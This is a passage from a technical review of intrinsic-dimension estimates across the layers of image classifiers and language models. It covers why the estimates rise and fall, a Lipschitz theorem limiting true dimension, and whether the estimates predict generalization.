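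Not every study finds a strong hump. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes its estimates for small mixture-of-experts models as stable across layers. The estimates varied more by corpus, and were lowest for TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories, and higher for Wikipedia articles and web pages. This pattern fits the low peaks that Cheng and colleagues found on novels.

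### The second peak

Cheng and colleagues saw a second rise near the output in all five of their models but did not analyse it further. It was less prominent than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. Baroni and colleagues found a late second peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen, but not in Gemma, Llama or Mistral.

The two studies used the same versions of Llama and Mistral, so whether these two models show a second peak depends on the measurement method. The first study applied GRIDE, with *k* between 16 and 128, to 20-token samples of normal text. The second used 100-word texts and TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours. Two groups may also judge the same curve differently when the second peak is faint. The evidence is much better for OLMo and Pythia, which show the second peak under both designs.

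The second peak may come from same-word clusters loosening in the last layers. Osman and colleagues found that this loosening produced a sharp late peak when the clusters contained about *k* points. Ordinary text has clusters of many sizes, so at almost any *k* some of them are close to that size. This would make the second peak depend on *k*, as the disagreement over Llama and Mistral suggests. It would not explain the second peak of iGPT, whose points are averages over whole images and do not cluster by final token.

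Another possibility is that late layers bring back details of individual tokens because the model has to choose one. Valeriani and colleagues describe the last part of ESM-2 and iGPT as a decoder that rebuilds the input from a compressed version. In ESM-2 the last rise continues to about the dimension of the input, without peaking. This fits their explanation, since a masked model must reproduce the original tokens.

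### What the differences in design may explain

The table compares the main studies. For Valeriani and colleagues, the first number of points is for proteins and the second for images.

| Study | One point is | Points per cloud | Estimator | After the first peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | the average over a sequence | 25,299; 90,000 | TwoNN | plateau and final rise (proteins); second peak in the larger image models |
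| Cheng and colleagues | the last of 20 tokens | 10,000 | GRIDE | fall, then a weaker second peak |
| Baroni and colleagues | the last token of 100 words | 10,000 | TwoNN | fall, with a second peak in three of six models |
| Mabrok | any token of a passage | about 1,800 | TwoNN, Levina–Bickel | fall towards the output |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may partly explain why they disagree with Valeriani and colleagues about which layers hold the most meaning. Averaging seems to matter less for the shape of the profile. The larger iGPT models, measured with averaged tokens, have a peak, a dip and a second peak, much like the language models measured with last tokens. Only the protein models have the long plateau, and they differ from all the others in both training objective and data. Measuring a masked model of ordinary text in the same way would show whether the objective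 or the data is responsible.

The choice of point probably affects the height of the peak. Viswanathan and colleagues found about 10 dimensions for the tokens of a single text, while the last tokens of unrelated texts gave about 40. Mabrok's clouds contain the tokens of several passages, and their peaks of 19 to 30 fall between these values. The models and the numbers of points also differ, so this ordering is only suggestive.

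Representing each text by its final token also determines where the profile starts. At the input of a language model, a token's vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. All of Cheng and colleagues' texts have the same length, so the distance between any two that end in the same token is zero there. Estimators based on ratios of distances cannot use such pairs. The first attention step separates them, because the texts before the final token differ. The estimate at the input is therefore a poor baseline for judging how far the profile rises. For a related reason, Mabrok left out the input layer, where the Levina–Bickel estimates were inflated.

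The evidence on text length is mixed. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiments on Pythia and OPT with 128-token inputs from the Pile and got very similar results. Baroni and colleagues report that the highest estimate largely follows input length, with 100-word passages giving the largest values, followed by 18-word sentences and then sentences of 8 to 13 words. But their short sentences fill fixed templates from short word lists, so they differ from the passages in variety as well as length, and one set also had fewer points. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is cleaner, and it suggests that beyond about 20 tokens the length of ordinary text matters little, at least for Pythia and OPT.

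Prompts built from a fixed template can also differ from running text by all ending with the same token, as in the arithmetic task of the 28-model study. In the terms of Osman and colleagues, a cloud of such prompts is always in the local regime, and its dimension reflects only how the questions differ. A cloud of running text mixes this variation with differences between final words. Templated prompts and running text can therefore give profiles with different shapes in the same model, even with the same estimator and *k*.

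## What makes the estimate rise and then fall

The estimated dimension may rise in the early layers of an image classifier because, as Ansuini and colleagues proposed, these layers remove variation that dominates the images but is unrelated to their categories. Two photographs of the same breed of dog can differ greatly in brightness or contrast. These differences change many pixel values together, which stretches the point cloud along a few directions. If a cloud is much longer than it is wide, a point's nearest neighbours lie mostly along the cloud's length, and the estimated dimension is low. When a layer shrinks the long directions, the other directions have more effect on the distances between neighbours, and the estimate rises.

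### Removing a dominant direction

Ansuini and colleagues tested this idea on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where their small network had shown no initial rise. For each image, they picked a random number between 0 and 100 and added it to every pixel. This stretches the cloud along the direction in which all pixels increase together. TwoNN's estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly, and its profile now rose before it fell.

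The network can remove the added brightness in its first layer. If a filter's weights sum to zero, adding the same constant to every pixel does not change the filter's output. Ansuini and colleagues compare the early layers to whitening, a standard procedure that rescales data so that they vary equally in all directions.

The experiment shows that one dominant, irrelevant direction is enough to produce a hump. This makes it plausible, but does not show, that brightness and contrast cause the hump in networks trained on photographs. Random brightness gives the images one more way to differ, so they cannot need fewer coordinates than before, but the estimate fell by ten. The estimate at the input was therefore too low for the altered digits, and at least part of the rise that followed was a recovery from that error.

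Differences in contrast can cause a similar error. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* simulated a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud in 100 coordinates and multiplied each point by its own random factor, which leaves the dimension at 70. DANCo, which compares distances and angles with those of synthetic samples, estimated 22.8. Dividing each point by its known factor raised the estimate to 71.9. A modified DANCo that ignores the average angle between neighbours gave 66.7 without this correction. In four pretrained image classifiers, the two versions differed most at the layers where the modified version's estimate peaked, and there the standard version's estimate was 100 to 214 dimensions lower. Variation in scale between points may therefore distort estimates inside networks as well as at the input.

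### Generating and selecting features

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that dimension rises because early layers generate many features of an image, and falls because later layers select the few that help to classify it. They trained one network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They measured the dimension of each category separately with two estimators. The local estimator used distances to nearest neighbours, and the global one used path lengths through a graph that links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. Both estimates rose and then fell across the layers.

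Both networks showed these tendencies to some extent before training. In the untrained ResNet, the local estimate rose almost steadily with depth. Training raised it slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the final ones, so training explains the fall in this network much better than the rise. The untrained networks studied by Ansuini and colleagues and by Doimo had shown no such rise.

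Recanatesi and colleagues explain the fall by noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so the weights jitter. They model this jitter as random noise of size σ on the weights of the output layer. Let *h* be the hidden representation, *w* the weights of one output unit, *y* the target value, and ξ a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error is then

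E[(y − (w + σξ)·h)²] = (y − w·h)² + σ²|h|²

The noise has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes and the noise adds only a penalty on the length of *h*. Suppose *h* has two entries, *a* and *b*, and the output unit depends only on *a*, with a weight of 1. The expected error is (y − a)² + σ²(a² + b²). The entry *b* does not affect the prediction but adds σ²b² to the error, so the minimum lies at b = 0 and a = y/(1 + σ²). The noise therefore eliminates the direction that the task does not use and slightly shrinks the other.

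Recanatesi and colleagues prove that in linear networks, the best hidden representation has no component outside the directions that the output weights use. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, some irrelevant variation may have to remain because activations cannot be negative.

They also tested the mechanism by adding noise to the weights during training. In a network of seven layers with 200 units each, this made the dimension fall more strongly with depth. They report the same effect for smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, but do not show those data. Doubling the number of units in the Fashion-MNIST network hardly changed the dimension. These results are good evidence that noise contributes to the fall. The derivation covers only two layers and assumes independent noise of equal size on every weight, whereas the noise in real updates is correlated.

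The explanation of the rise is weaker. Recanatesi and colleagues argue that a layer expands the dimension when this helps to separate the categories. For example, no straight line separates points inside a circle from points outside it, but a threshold on the extra feature x² + y² does. Adding this feature raises the linear dimension from 2 to 3. The intrinsic dimension stays at 2, because the points (x, y, x² + y²) lie on a bowl-shaped surface. No smooth feature that a layer computes from its input can raise the intrinsic dimension, because the input already determines its value.

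### Adding context in language models

For language models, Mabrok attributes the rise to early layers integrating context and the fall to compression towards the prediction. The last-token representation starts with no information about the preceding words, and attention adds it. Schulte and Rügamer describe a similar intuition, that a model has to move the vectors of different texts into different areas of the space to predict the next token well.

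Mabrok bases this account on the shape of the profiles in six models, but the profiles would look the same under other explanations. If context drives the rise, we might expect longer texts to give a higher peak. Cheng and colleagues saw no clear effect of text length, although their shortest texts, at 20 tokens, may already supply most of the context that matters.

### Why a layer cannot raise the limit dimension

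All these accounts assume that a layer can raise the dimension of its input. Schulte and Rügamer proved that an ordinary layer cannot, if dimension means the limit dimension, which mathematicians define through ever smaller neighbourhoods. The proof needs only one property of the layer. A function *f* is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number *L* such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for all points *x* and *y*. In other words, the function never stretches a distance by more than a factor of *L*. Multiplication by a matrix is Lipschitz, with *L* equal to the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. ReLU is Lipschitz with L = 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Convolutions, pooling and the usual normalization layers also qualify. Applying one Lipschitz function after another gives a Lipschitz function, whose constant is at most the product of the two constants.

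To find the Hausdorff dimension of a set, we cover it with small pieces, raise the diameter of each piece to a power *s*, and add up the results. A line of length 1 cut into *n* equal pieces gives n · (1/n)^s = n^(1−s). As the pieces shrink, this total goes to zero if *s* is above 1 and grows without limit if *s* is below 1, so the dimension of the line is 1. In general, the Hausdorff dimension is the value of *s* at which the smallest achievable total switches from infinite to zero.

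A Lipschitz function with constant *L* maps the pieces covering a set to pieces covering its image, and it multiplies each diameter by at most *L*. The sum of the diameters, each raised to the power *s*, is therefore multiplied by at most L^s. Because L^s is fixed, if the sum can be made arbitrarily small for the original set, it can also be made arbitrarily small for the image. This holds for every *s* above the original set's dimension, so the image cannot have a higher dimension.

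The argument for the pointwise dimension, which the common estimators target, is as short. Let μ be the distribution of the points before the layer and ν the distribution after it. Every point within distance *r* of *x* lands within distance *Lr* of y = f(x). The larger ball around *y* therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball around *x*:

ν(B(y, Lr)) ≥ μ(B(x, r))

Take logarithms and divide by ln(Lr), which is negative for small *r* and so reverses the inequality:

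ln ν(B(y, Lr)) / ln(Lr) ≤ ln μ(B(x, r)) / (ln L + ln r)

As *r* goes to zero, ln *r* goes to minus infinity while ln *L* stays the same, so ln *L* becomes negligible. The left side tends to the pointwise dimension at *y* and the right side to the pointwise dimension at *x*, so the dimension at *y* is at most the dimension at *x*.

Repeating this at each layer shows that the limit dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. It stays the same if the layer also has a Lipschitz inverse, as multiplication by an invertible matrix does. It can fall where a layer merges different points, for example by setting negative activations to zero. Schulte and Rügamer extend the result to data on several disconnected manifolds by applying it to each manifold separately.

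The limit is essential to the proof. Suppose a ball of radius *r* around *x* holds a probability of r¹⁰, so the dimension is 10, and the layer has L = 100. The right side of the inequality is 20 at r = 10⁻⁴ and still 12.5 at r = 10⁻¹⁰. Even the larger of these balls contains only a fraction 10⁻⁴⁰ of the points. Neighbours in any real sample are much farther apart than this, so at those distances the inequality allows the apparent dimension to rise a great deal.

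### Clouds that the theorem does not cover

Standard attention is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs. Its output is a weighted average of vectors, and the weights depend on the input, so if the vectors can be arbitrarily long, a small change in the weights can move the output arbitrarily far. Schulte and Rügamer point out that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, so the theorem holds there. This restriction is mild because pixel values have a maximum and vocabularies are finite.

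Hard selection, such as routing tokens to a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model, is a more serious violation, since a tiny change in the input can switch the expert and make the output jump. Still, such jumps seem unable to raise the Hausdorff dimension. The layer is an ordinary one for each fixed choice of experts, and a finite union of pieces has the same dimension as its highest-dimensional piece.

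The theorem also requires that the representation at one layer fully determine the representation at the next. This holds for the convolutional classifiers, because Ansuini and colleagues recorded every unit of the layers they measured. In a transformer, the vector at one position does not by itself determine the vector at that position in the next layer, because attention also uses vectors from other positions.

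This matters for the vision transformers of Schulte and Rügamer, who recorded only the extra token that gathers information about the image. At the input, this token has the same vector for every image, so its cloud is a single point with dimension zero. After the first attention step, the vector depends on the image, and the cloud's dimension can be anything up to that of the images themselves. Later layers can add more information. The limit dimension of this cloud can therefore rise with depth, so a rising estimate does not contradict the theorem. The same is true of the averaged token vectors that Valeriani and colleagues used for image models.

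Last-token representations of text have this gap too, although Schulte and Rügamer treat the rising estimates for these representations as a violation of the theorem. They also argue, without relying on the theorem, that the set of possible texts is countable, so its representations have dimension zero at every layer. The conflict between theorem and measurement is therefore clearest for the convolutional classifiers, where the hump was first found.

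### Dimension at a finite scale

An estimator returns the dimension that the cloud appears to have at the distances between the sampled points. This finite-scale dimension can rise while the limit dimension stays the same. Suppose 100 points lie at random in a box with sides of 1,000, 1 and 1. They are 10 apart on average along the long side, so the nearest neighbours of most points lie in that direction. The short sides hardly affect the distances, and the estimated dimension is close to 1. Now let a layer divide only the first coordinate by 1,000. This layer is Lipschitz with L = 1, since no distance grows. The points now fill a cube with sides of 1 and have neighbours in all directions, so the estimate rises to close to 3, although the limit dimension is 3 both before and after the layer.

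Before the layer acts, the box would need 100,000 points to be as dense as the cube. With that many, the estimate would be close to 3 from the start. The altered MNIST digits behave like the box, with brightness as the long side.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues gave the same warning three years earlier in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). They call a rise in intrinsic dimension with depth "impossible for continuous smooth manifolds" and attribute the reported rises to estimating dimension from a discrete set of points. Their example is also a cloud of points with one greatly stretched coordinate, which a network could shrink.

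Cagnetta and colleagues' own data are synthetic. In their random hierarchy model, each category unfolds into a few high-level features, each of these into lower-level ones, and so on, with several interchangeable versions at every step. They trained a convolutional network on one such task and estimated the dimension from how quickly the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the number of points grows. The estimate fell at every layer, which they attribute to the absence of spurious or noisy directions in their data. This complements the luminance experiment, where adding such a direction produced a rise. However, the result comes from a single network, and the tasks are far simpler than recognizing photographs.

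For the convolutional classifiers, the theorem and the measurements together show that the limit dimension does not rise when the estimates do. The error in the estimates must also differ between layers, because a constant error could not turn a level or falling curve into a rising one. So a layer with a higher estimate does not necessarily have a higher limit dimension. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimensions.

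That conclusion depends on treating the limit dimension as the underlying one. Ansuini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the intrinsic dimension of real data always depends on the scale of distances. On this view, the box does become more three-dimensional at the scale of 100 points, and the hump is a real change in the geometry of the sample. But a finite-scale dimension is a weaker notion than the original one, because it depends on the number of points and the choice of *k* as well as on the cloud, and it is not the number of coordinates needed to describe the representations exactly.

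The theorem allows the dimension to fall, but the measured fall may not be a fall in the limit dimension. If training noise shrinks the data's spread along an irrelevant direction to exactly zero, the limit dimension drops. If it leaves even a very small spread, only the finite-scale dimension drops, which is the box example in reverse.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest using the theorem to test new estimators, because a reliable estimator's values should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They add that passing would not be enough to show that an estimator is right. The test is sensible for the limit dimension, but an estimator that passed it would have to count the thin sides of the box in full, including directions so thin that a researcher would normally call them noise.

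### Distances between neighbours

To find out what the estimates respond to, Schulte and Rügamer measured the distance from each last-token representation to its neighbours in Llama, Mistral and Pythia, using the same neighbours as GRIDE, from the first to the 64th. The distances grew with depth. In the early layers, the distances to the first and 64th neighbours grew by about the same amount. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster.

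The effect on the estimate depends on whether the distances grow by equal amounts or by equal factors. The table shows what TwoNN would return if every point had the same distances to its two nearest neighbours.

| Change | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.100 | 10.5 |
| Add 1 to both distances | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.050 | 20.5 |
| Double both distances | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.100 | 10.5 |
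| Add 1 to both squared distances | 1.414 | 1.487 | 1.051 | 20.0 |

Adding the same amount to the distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbors brings their ratio closer to 1 and roughly doubles the estimate, while doubling both distances changes neither. This shows how the numbers in the profile come about, but it doesn't identify the cause. TwoNN depends only on these ratios, so any rise in its estimate must appear as ratios closer to 1. A cloud that had really gained dimensions would show the same pattern.

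The last row of the table suggests one way the distances might grow by similar amounts. Each step in a transformer adds its result to the existing vector. If the added parts are about the same distance apart for any two texts, and their differences are perpendicular to the existing differences, then all squared distances increase by about the same amount, as they do when noise affects many coordinates, and the estimate rises. Schulte and Rügamer did not test this mechanism, but it fits their measurements and requires only that the additions vary in many directions on the scale of the distances between neighbours.

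In convolutional classifiers, the average distances to the first five neighbours also grew and shrank by similar amounts from layer to layer. When they shrink by equal amounts, the ratio between them moves away from 1 and the estimate falls, which fits the later layers.

### Size, angle and spread

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the growing distances. They first considered the ambient dimension, because points in spaces with many coordinates tend to be far apart and nearly equidistant. The ambient dimension is 4,096 at every layer of the three language models, so it cannot explain why the estimates rise and fall. In the image classifiers it changes with depth, but not in the same pattern as the estimates.

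Another possibility was that the representations of different texts point in increasingly different directions with depth. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over pairs of texts, it was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia, and it hardly changed between layers. Viswanathan and colleagues had found that it rises with depth in Llama, but they compared tokens of the same text.

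The norm of the representations, meaning their distance from the origin, matched the neighbour distances much better. In the language models and vision transformers, it grew with depth along a similar curve, excluding the last layer, where a final normalization changes the norm abruptly. Schulte and Rügamer think this growth very likely drives the increase in neighbour distances, and therefore the estimates.

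The second part of that claim does not follow. Two vectors of length *R* with cosine similarity *c* are R · √(2(1 − c)) apart, which is 1.26*R* for c = 0.2 and 0.63*R* for c = 0.8. If *R* grows and *c* stays the same for every pair, all distances grow by the same factor and the estimate does not change. A larger norm can explain why neighbours move apart, but a rising estimate requires some further change in how the vectors differ. The norm also tends to fall with depth in the convolutional classifiers, although their estimates rise at first too. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge part of the difficulty when they ask whether the expansion is uniform or happens mainly along certain directions.

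They answer with the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance of a cloud is spread over straight directions. After centring the cloud on its mean, compute the share pᵢ of the total variance that lies along each principal component. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If the variance is spread equally over *D* directions, S = ln *D*, so e^S gives an effective number of directions, similar to the participation ratio. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the entropy is 0.87 and the effective number is 2.4. For the long box, the entropy is close to 0 and the effective number is very close to 1. After the layer shrinks the long side, the entropy rises to ln 3 and the effective number to 3. A Lipschitz layer can therefore raise the entropy without contradicting the theorem.

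In all three language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in later ones, much like the estimated intrinsic dimension. The same was true of the vision transformers and the four convolutional classifiers that Schulte and Rügamer examined. They propose that the profile of the estimates reflects how the variance spreads over more straight directions in the early layers and concentrates in fewer later on. This is compatible with the removal of a dominant direction, which also evens out the variance.

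This reading remains an interpretation, although the match in shape across so many kinds of network makes it attractive. No formal result links intrinsic dimension to this entropy, since earlier theory concerned entropy measured on the manifold itself. The two are also not interchangeable. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues compared the real cloud with a Gaussian cloud that had the same covariance matrix, and therefore the same entropy. TwoNN's estimate was far higher for the Gaussian cloud.

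Untrained networks give another reason to doubt that the spread of variance fully explains the hump. In VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues found that the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance followed qualitatively the same profile with random weights as after training, while the TwoNN profile was flat before training and humped afterward. The number of components depends on the same eigenvalues as the entropy, but weighs them differently. Schulte and Rügamer compared entropy and estimated dimension only in pretrained networks. If the entropy of an untrained VGG-16 also rises and falls while the TwoNN estimate stays flat, something besides the spread of variance must contribute to the hump.

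## Whether dimension predicts how well a network generalizes

An estimate of dimension that misses the limit dimension can still be useful if it tracks an important property of the network. Most researchers have looked for a link with generalization, or good performance on inputs the network did not see in training. Image classifiers with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer make fewer errors on new photographs, but there are signs that language models whose dimension peaks higher and in an earlier layer predict text better.

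### Fourteen classifiers on the same photographs

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer in each of their 14 networks, using about 2,000 training images from all categories. They compared it with the top-5 error on test images, the share of images whose true category is not among the network's five best guesses. The dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Its correlation with the error was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. Since the estimate needs only training images, they proposed it as a substitute for measuring accuracy on a separate test set.

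These dimensions are low enough for TwoNN to estimate fairly accurately. With 2,000 points, the standard error is about 0.3 at a dimension of 12 and 0.6 at 25, so chance cannot explain the spread. But the networks also differ in many other ways. Deeper ResNets make fewer errors, so anything that changes steadily with depth would correlate with the error almost as well. Konz and Mazurowski noted in 2024 that it was unknown whether the link holds for data other than ImageNet.

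A good classifier may also lower the estimate without changing the number of directions. The sample had about two images per category, and a good classifier places an image close to its partner and far from everything else. The second neighbour is then much farther away than the first, and a large ratio between these distances lowers TwoNN's estimate. Suppose the ratios in a cloud give an estimate of 20, which means their average logarithm is 0.05. If one image in ten had a ratio of 1.5 instead, the average would rise to about 0.086 and the maximum-likelihood estimate would fall to 11.7. This drop is more than half of the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-152. Discarding the largest ratios would weaken the effect, and the estimate for VGG-16 stayed stable when Ansuini and colleagues changed the number of images, so it probably does not explain the whole correlation. Repeating the measurement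 with one image per category would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Random and wrong labels

Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, so that an image's label had nothing to do with its content. The network reached zero training error but could only guess on new digits. The dimension of its representations grew considerably in the second half of the network instead of falling, and at the output it came close to 10, the highest value possible with 10 output units.

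Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied a milder case in which 40% of the training images had a wrong label chosen at random. They tracked the dimension of the second-to-last layer during training, using the Levina–Bickel formula on test images. With correct labels, the dimension fell and test accuracy rose until both levelled off. With the wrong labels, the dimension fell less far and then climbed again, while test accuracy rose and then dropped. They saw this in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and found similar trends on house numbers and on CIFAR-100, a set with 100 categories.

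Ma and colleagues argue that to memorize a wrong label, a network has to move the image's representation. A cat labelled "dog" moves towards the dogs, where it is an outlier, and the neighbourhoods there need extra dimensions to include it. However, their estimates may reflect how tightly the categories cluster, and the clusters would also loosen as the network memorized wrong labels. In their main experiments, they computed distances within batches of 128 images and used 20 neighbours. With ten categories, a batch holds about 13 images of each, so an image's 20 nearest neighbours must include images from other categories. If the categories form tight clusters, most of these neighbours are much closer than the twentieth, and the formula gives a low estimate.

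Ma and colleagues then used the dimension to steer training. When it rises more than two standard deviations above its average over a preceding window of epochs, their method returns the network to the previous epoch. From then on it trains on a mixture of the given label *y* and the network's own prediction ŷ:

y* = α · y + (1 − α) · ŷ, with α = exp(−(i/T) · LIDᵢ / LID_min)

Here *i* is the current epoch, *T* is the total number of epochs, LIDᵢ is the current dimension, and LID_min is the lowest dimension in any earlier epoch. A higher dimension gives a smaller α, which puts less weight on the given labels. The table shows the accuracy on test images for some of the paper's settings. The last column shows the best result from four other methods that correct the labels or the training objective.

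| Training data | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Dimension-driven | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 73.5% | 83.4% | 82.8% |
| MNIST | 60% | 45.5% | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| House numbers | 60% | 38.5% | 80.9% | 62.6% |

The method clearly works, and its networks had a lower dimension than those trained with competing methods. But it changes the labels and only measures the dimension. Even when the dimension stays at its minimum, the factor i/T lowers α to 0.61 halfway through training and 0.37 at the end. If the dimension has risen to 1.5 times its minimum by the midpoint, α is 0.47 instead. A run with the same schedule but the ratio of dimensions fixed at 1 would show how much the dimension contributes.

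Neither a low dimension nor a rise in dimension is a reliable sign on its own of how well a network generalizes. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues compared with their own produced a network with both a low dimension and a low accuracy, which they attributed to underfitting (learning too little from the data). In the extreme case, a network that maps every image to the same point has dimension zero and cannot classify anything. Dimension can also rise without substantial overfitting, as it did in the last hidden layer of the VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

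Low local dimension may also be associated with robustness. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, tend to lie in neighbourhoods of higher dimension. They also cite a 2017 theoretical result that the change needed to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier shrinks as the local dimension grows.

### The dimension of the training data

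In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues used training images whose own dimension they could control. According to Cheng and colleagues, Pope and Zhu's team found that networks learn image sets of lower dimension more easily.

This fits the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. A network may need fewer samples if only some directions matter for the task and it learns to ignore the rest.

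This result comes from comparing data sets, whereas the correlation in the 14 classifiers comes from comparing networks on the same data. The dimension of ImageNet therefore cannot explain why ResNet-152 makes fewer errors on it than AlexNet. Konz and Mazurowski connect the two results by citing an earlier study's finding that the dimension of the last hidden layer is at most roughly that of the data set. This upper bound does not determine how far below it the dimension should be in a network that generalizes well.

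### How many clouds a flat boundary can separate

The last layer of a classifier separates categories with flat boundaries, so a useful hidden layer is one whose categories can be separated that way. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018) developed a theory of when this is possible, and *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied it to deep networks. The representations of all inputs in one category, such as all pictures of dogs, form a cloud called an object manifold. Suppose each of *P* such clouds in a layer of *N* units is labeled plus or minus at random. In large layers, as *P* grows, the probability that a hyperplane (a flat boundary with one dimension less than the space) can separate the plus clouds from the minus clouds drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The value of *P*/*N* at the drop is the capacity.

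The capacity is at most 2, which it reaches when every cloud is a single point. A counting formula published by Thomas Cover in 1965 explains this number. For *P* points in general position, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

2 · [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Four points in a plane give 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. In general, the formula gives exactly half of all labellings when P = 2N.

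Clouds with some extent are harder to separate. Suppose each one stretches very far in *D* directions. A hyperplane that is not parallel to all these directions would cut through a cloud, so the *P* clouds use up P · D of the *N* dimensions. In the remaining N − PD dimensions every cloud shrinks to a point, and the limit for points applies:

P = 2(N − PD), which gives P/N = 2 / (2D + 1)

A layer with 4,096 units can separate 8,192 points, but only about 390 clouds that each extend very far in ten directions, or about 200 that do so in twenty. Real clouds lie between these extremes. Clouds with a small radius compared with the distances between them behave almost like points whatever their dimension, and dimension matters more as the radius grows. A network can therefore make its categories easier to separate by shrinking the clouds, removing directions from them, or both. The number of clouds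 a layer can separate also depends on how their centres correlate, according to the summary of the theory in *Digital twins for understanding mechanisms of learning disabilities*.

The theory supports the idea that low dimension helps, but it uses a different measure from intrinsic dimension. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* defines this dimension as a measure of the spread of the cloud's anchor points, which fix the position of the separating hyperplane. Calculating it requires labels, which is why Konz and Mazurowski preferred intrinsic dimension. It also describes one category at a time, while the estimates for the 14 classifiers pool all categories. So the correlation of 0.94 is compatible with the theory but does not test it.

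### Learning new categories from a few examples

A higher dimension can help a network learn a new category from only one or two examples. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 theory by Sorscher and colleagues for this, and a simplified calculation shows how it can happen.

Suppose two categories have centres a distance Δ apart. The classifier sees one example of each and assigns a new image to the closer example. All points lie at distance *R* from the centre of their category, and each category varies along its own *D* directions, all perpendicular to one another and to the line between the centres. Let *u* be the offset of the example from its centre and *w* the offset of a new image of the same category. The squared distance from the new image to the correct example is 2R² − 2w·u, and to the wrong one it is Δ² + 2R². The classifier is right when

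Δ² + 2w·u > 0

The product w·u is positive or negative with equal probability, and its standard deviation is R²/√D. The signal Δ² is therefore Δ²√D / (2R²) times the standard deviation of the noise. If Δ = R, this ratio is 1 for *D* = 4 and 2 for *D* = 16, giving accuracies of roughly 84% and 98%. Random offsets in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the single example's peculiarities rarely move it away from the new image.

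In the capacity problem, the hyperplane has to put every point of every cloud on the correct side, so each additional direction in which a cloud varies adds a constraint. In the few-example problem, the classifier only has to be right most of the time, and a fixed amount of variation causes fewer errors when it is spread over more directions. High dimension can therefore hurt in the first problem and help in the second without the theories contradicting each other.

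St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied a theory of this kind to both networks and brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. Across most layers of the networks, accuracy improved mainly because the effective number of dimensions increased. Across human visual cortex, accuracy varied mainly with the distance between the manifolds' centres. So higher dimension is evidently not the only way to learn from few examples.

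Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks whose image representations spread over more dimensions better predicted monkey neuron responses and human brain scans. They tested the predictions on images left out of the fit, so the advantage does not come merely from fitting the measurements more flexibly. These networks were also better at learning new categories of images. Elmoznino and Bonner present these results as evidence against the popular view that good networks compress their representations.

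They measured the linear dimension of the subspaces that the images occupy, so their result contradicts the correlation in the 14 classifiers less directly than it seems to. Linear and intrinsic dimension differ widely in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, so a network can have a high linear dimension and a low intrinsic dimension.

### Language models

For language models, Cheng and colleagues compared the ID peak with average surprisal, which is lower for a model that predicts text better, across 15 combinations of five models and three corpora. Surprisal had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.46 with the height of the peak (p = 0.09), so higher peaks tended to go with better prediction. Its correlation with the relative depth at which the peak begins was 0.65 (p = 0.01), so models whose peaks began earlier tended to predict better. They suggest that a model which finishes its main analysis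 of the text early has more layers left to refine the prediction.

The p-values are valid only if the 15 points are independent, but the points come from only five models. The peak begins at nearly the same layer on all three corpora, so the second correlation is based on about five distinct starting layers, one of which is OPT's late start at layer 17. The first correlation may come partly from differences between the corpora. Every model had its lowest peak on Bookcorpus, whose lower-case novels are probably also harder to predict for models trained mostly on other text. That would produce a negative correlation even if better models did not have higher peaks. The two models with the highest peaks, OPT and Pythia, are also among the older ones. Correlations within each corpus would remove the differences between corpora, but with five models each they would be weak evidence.

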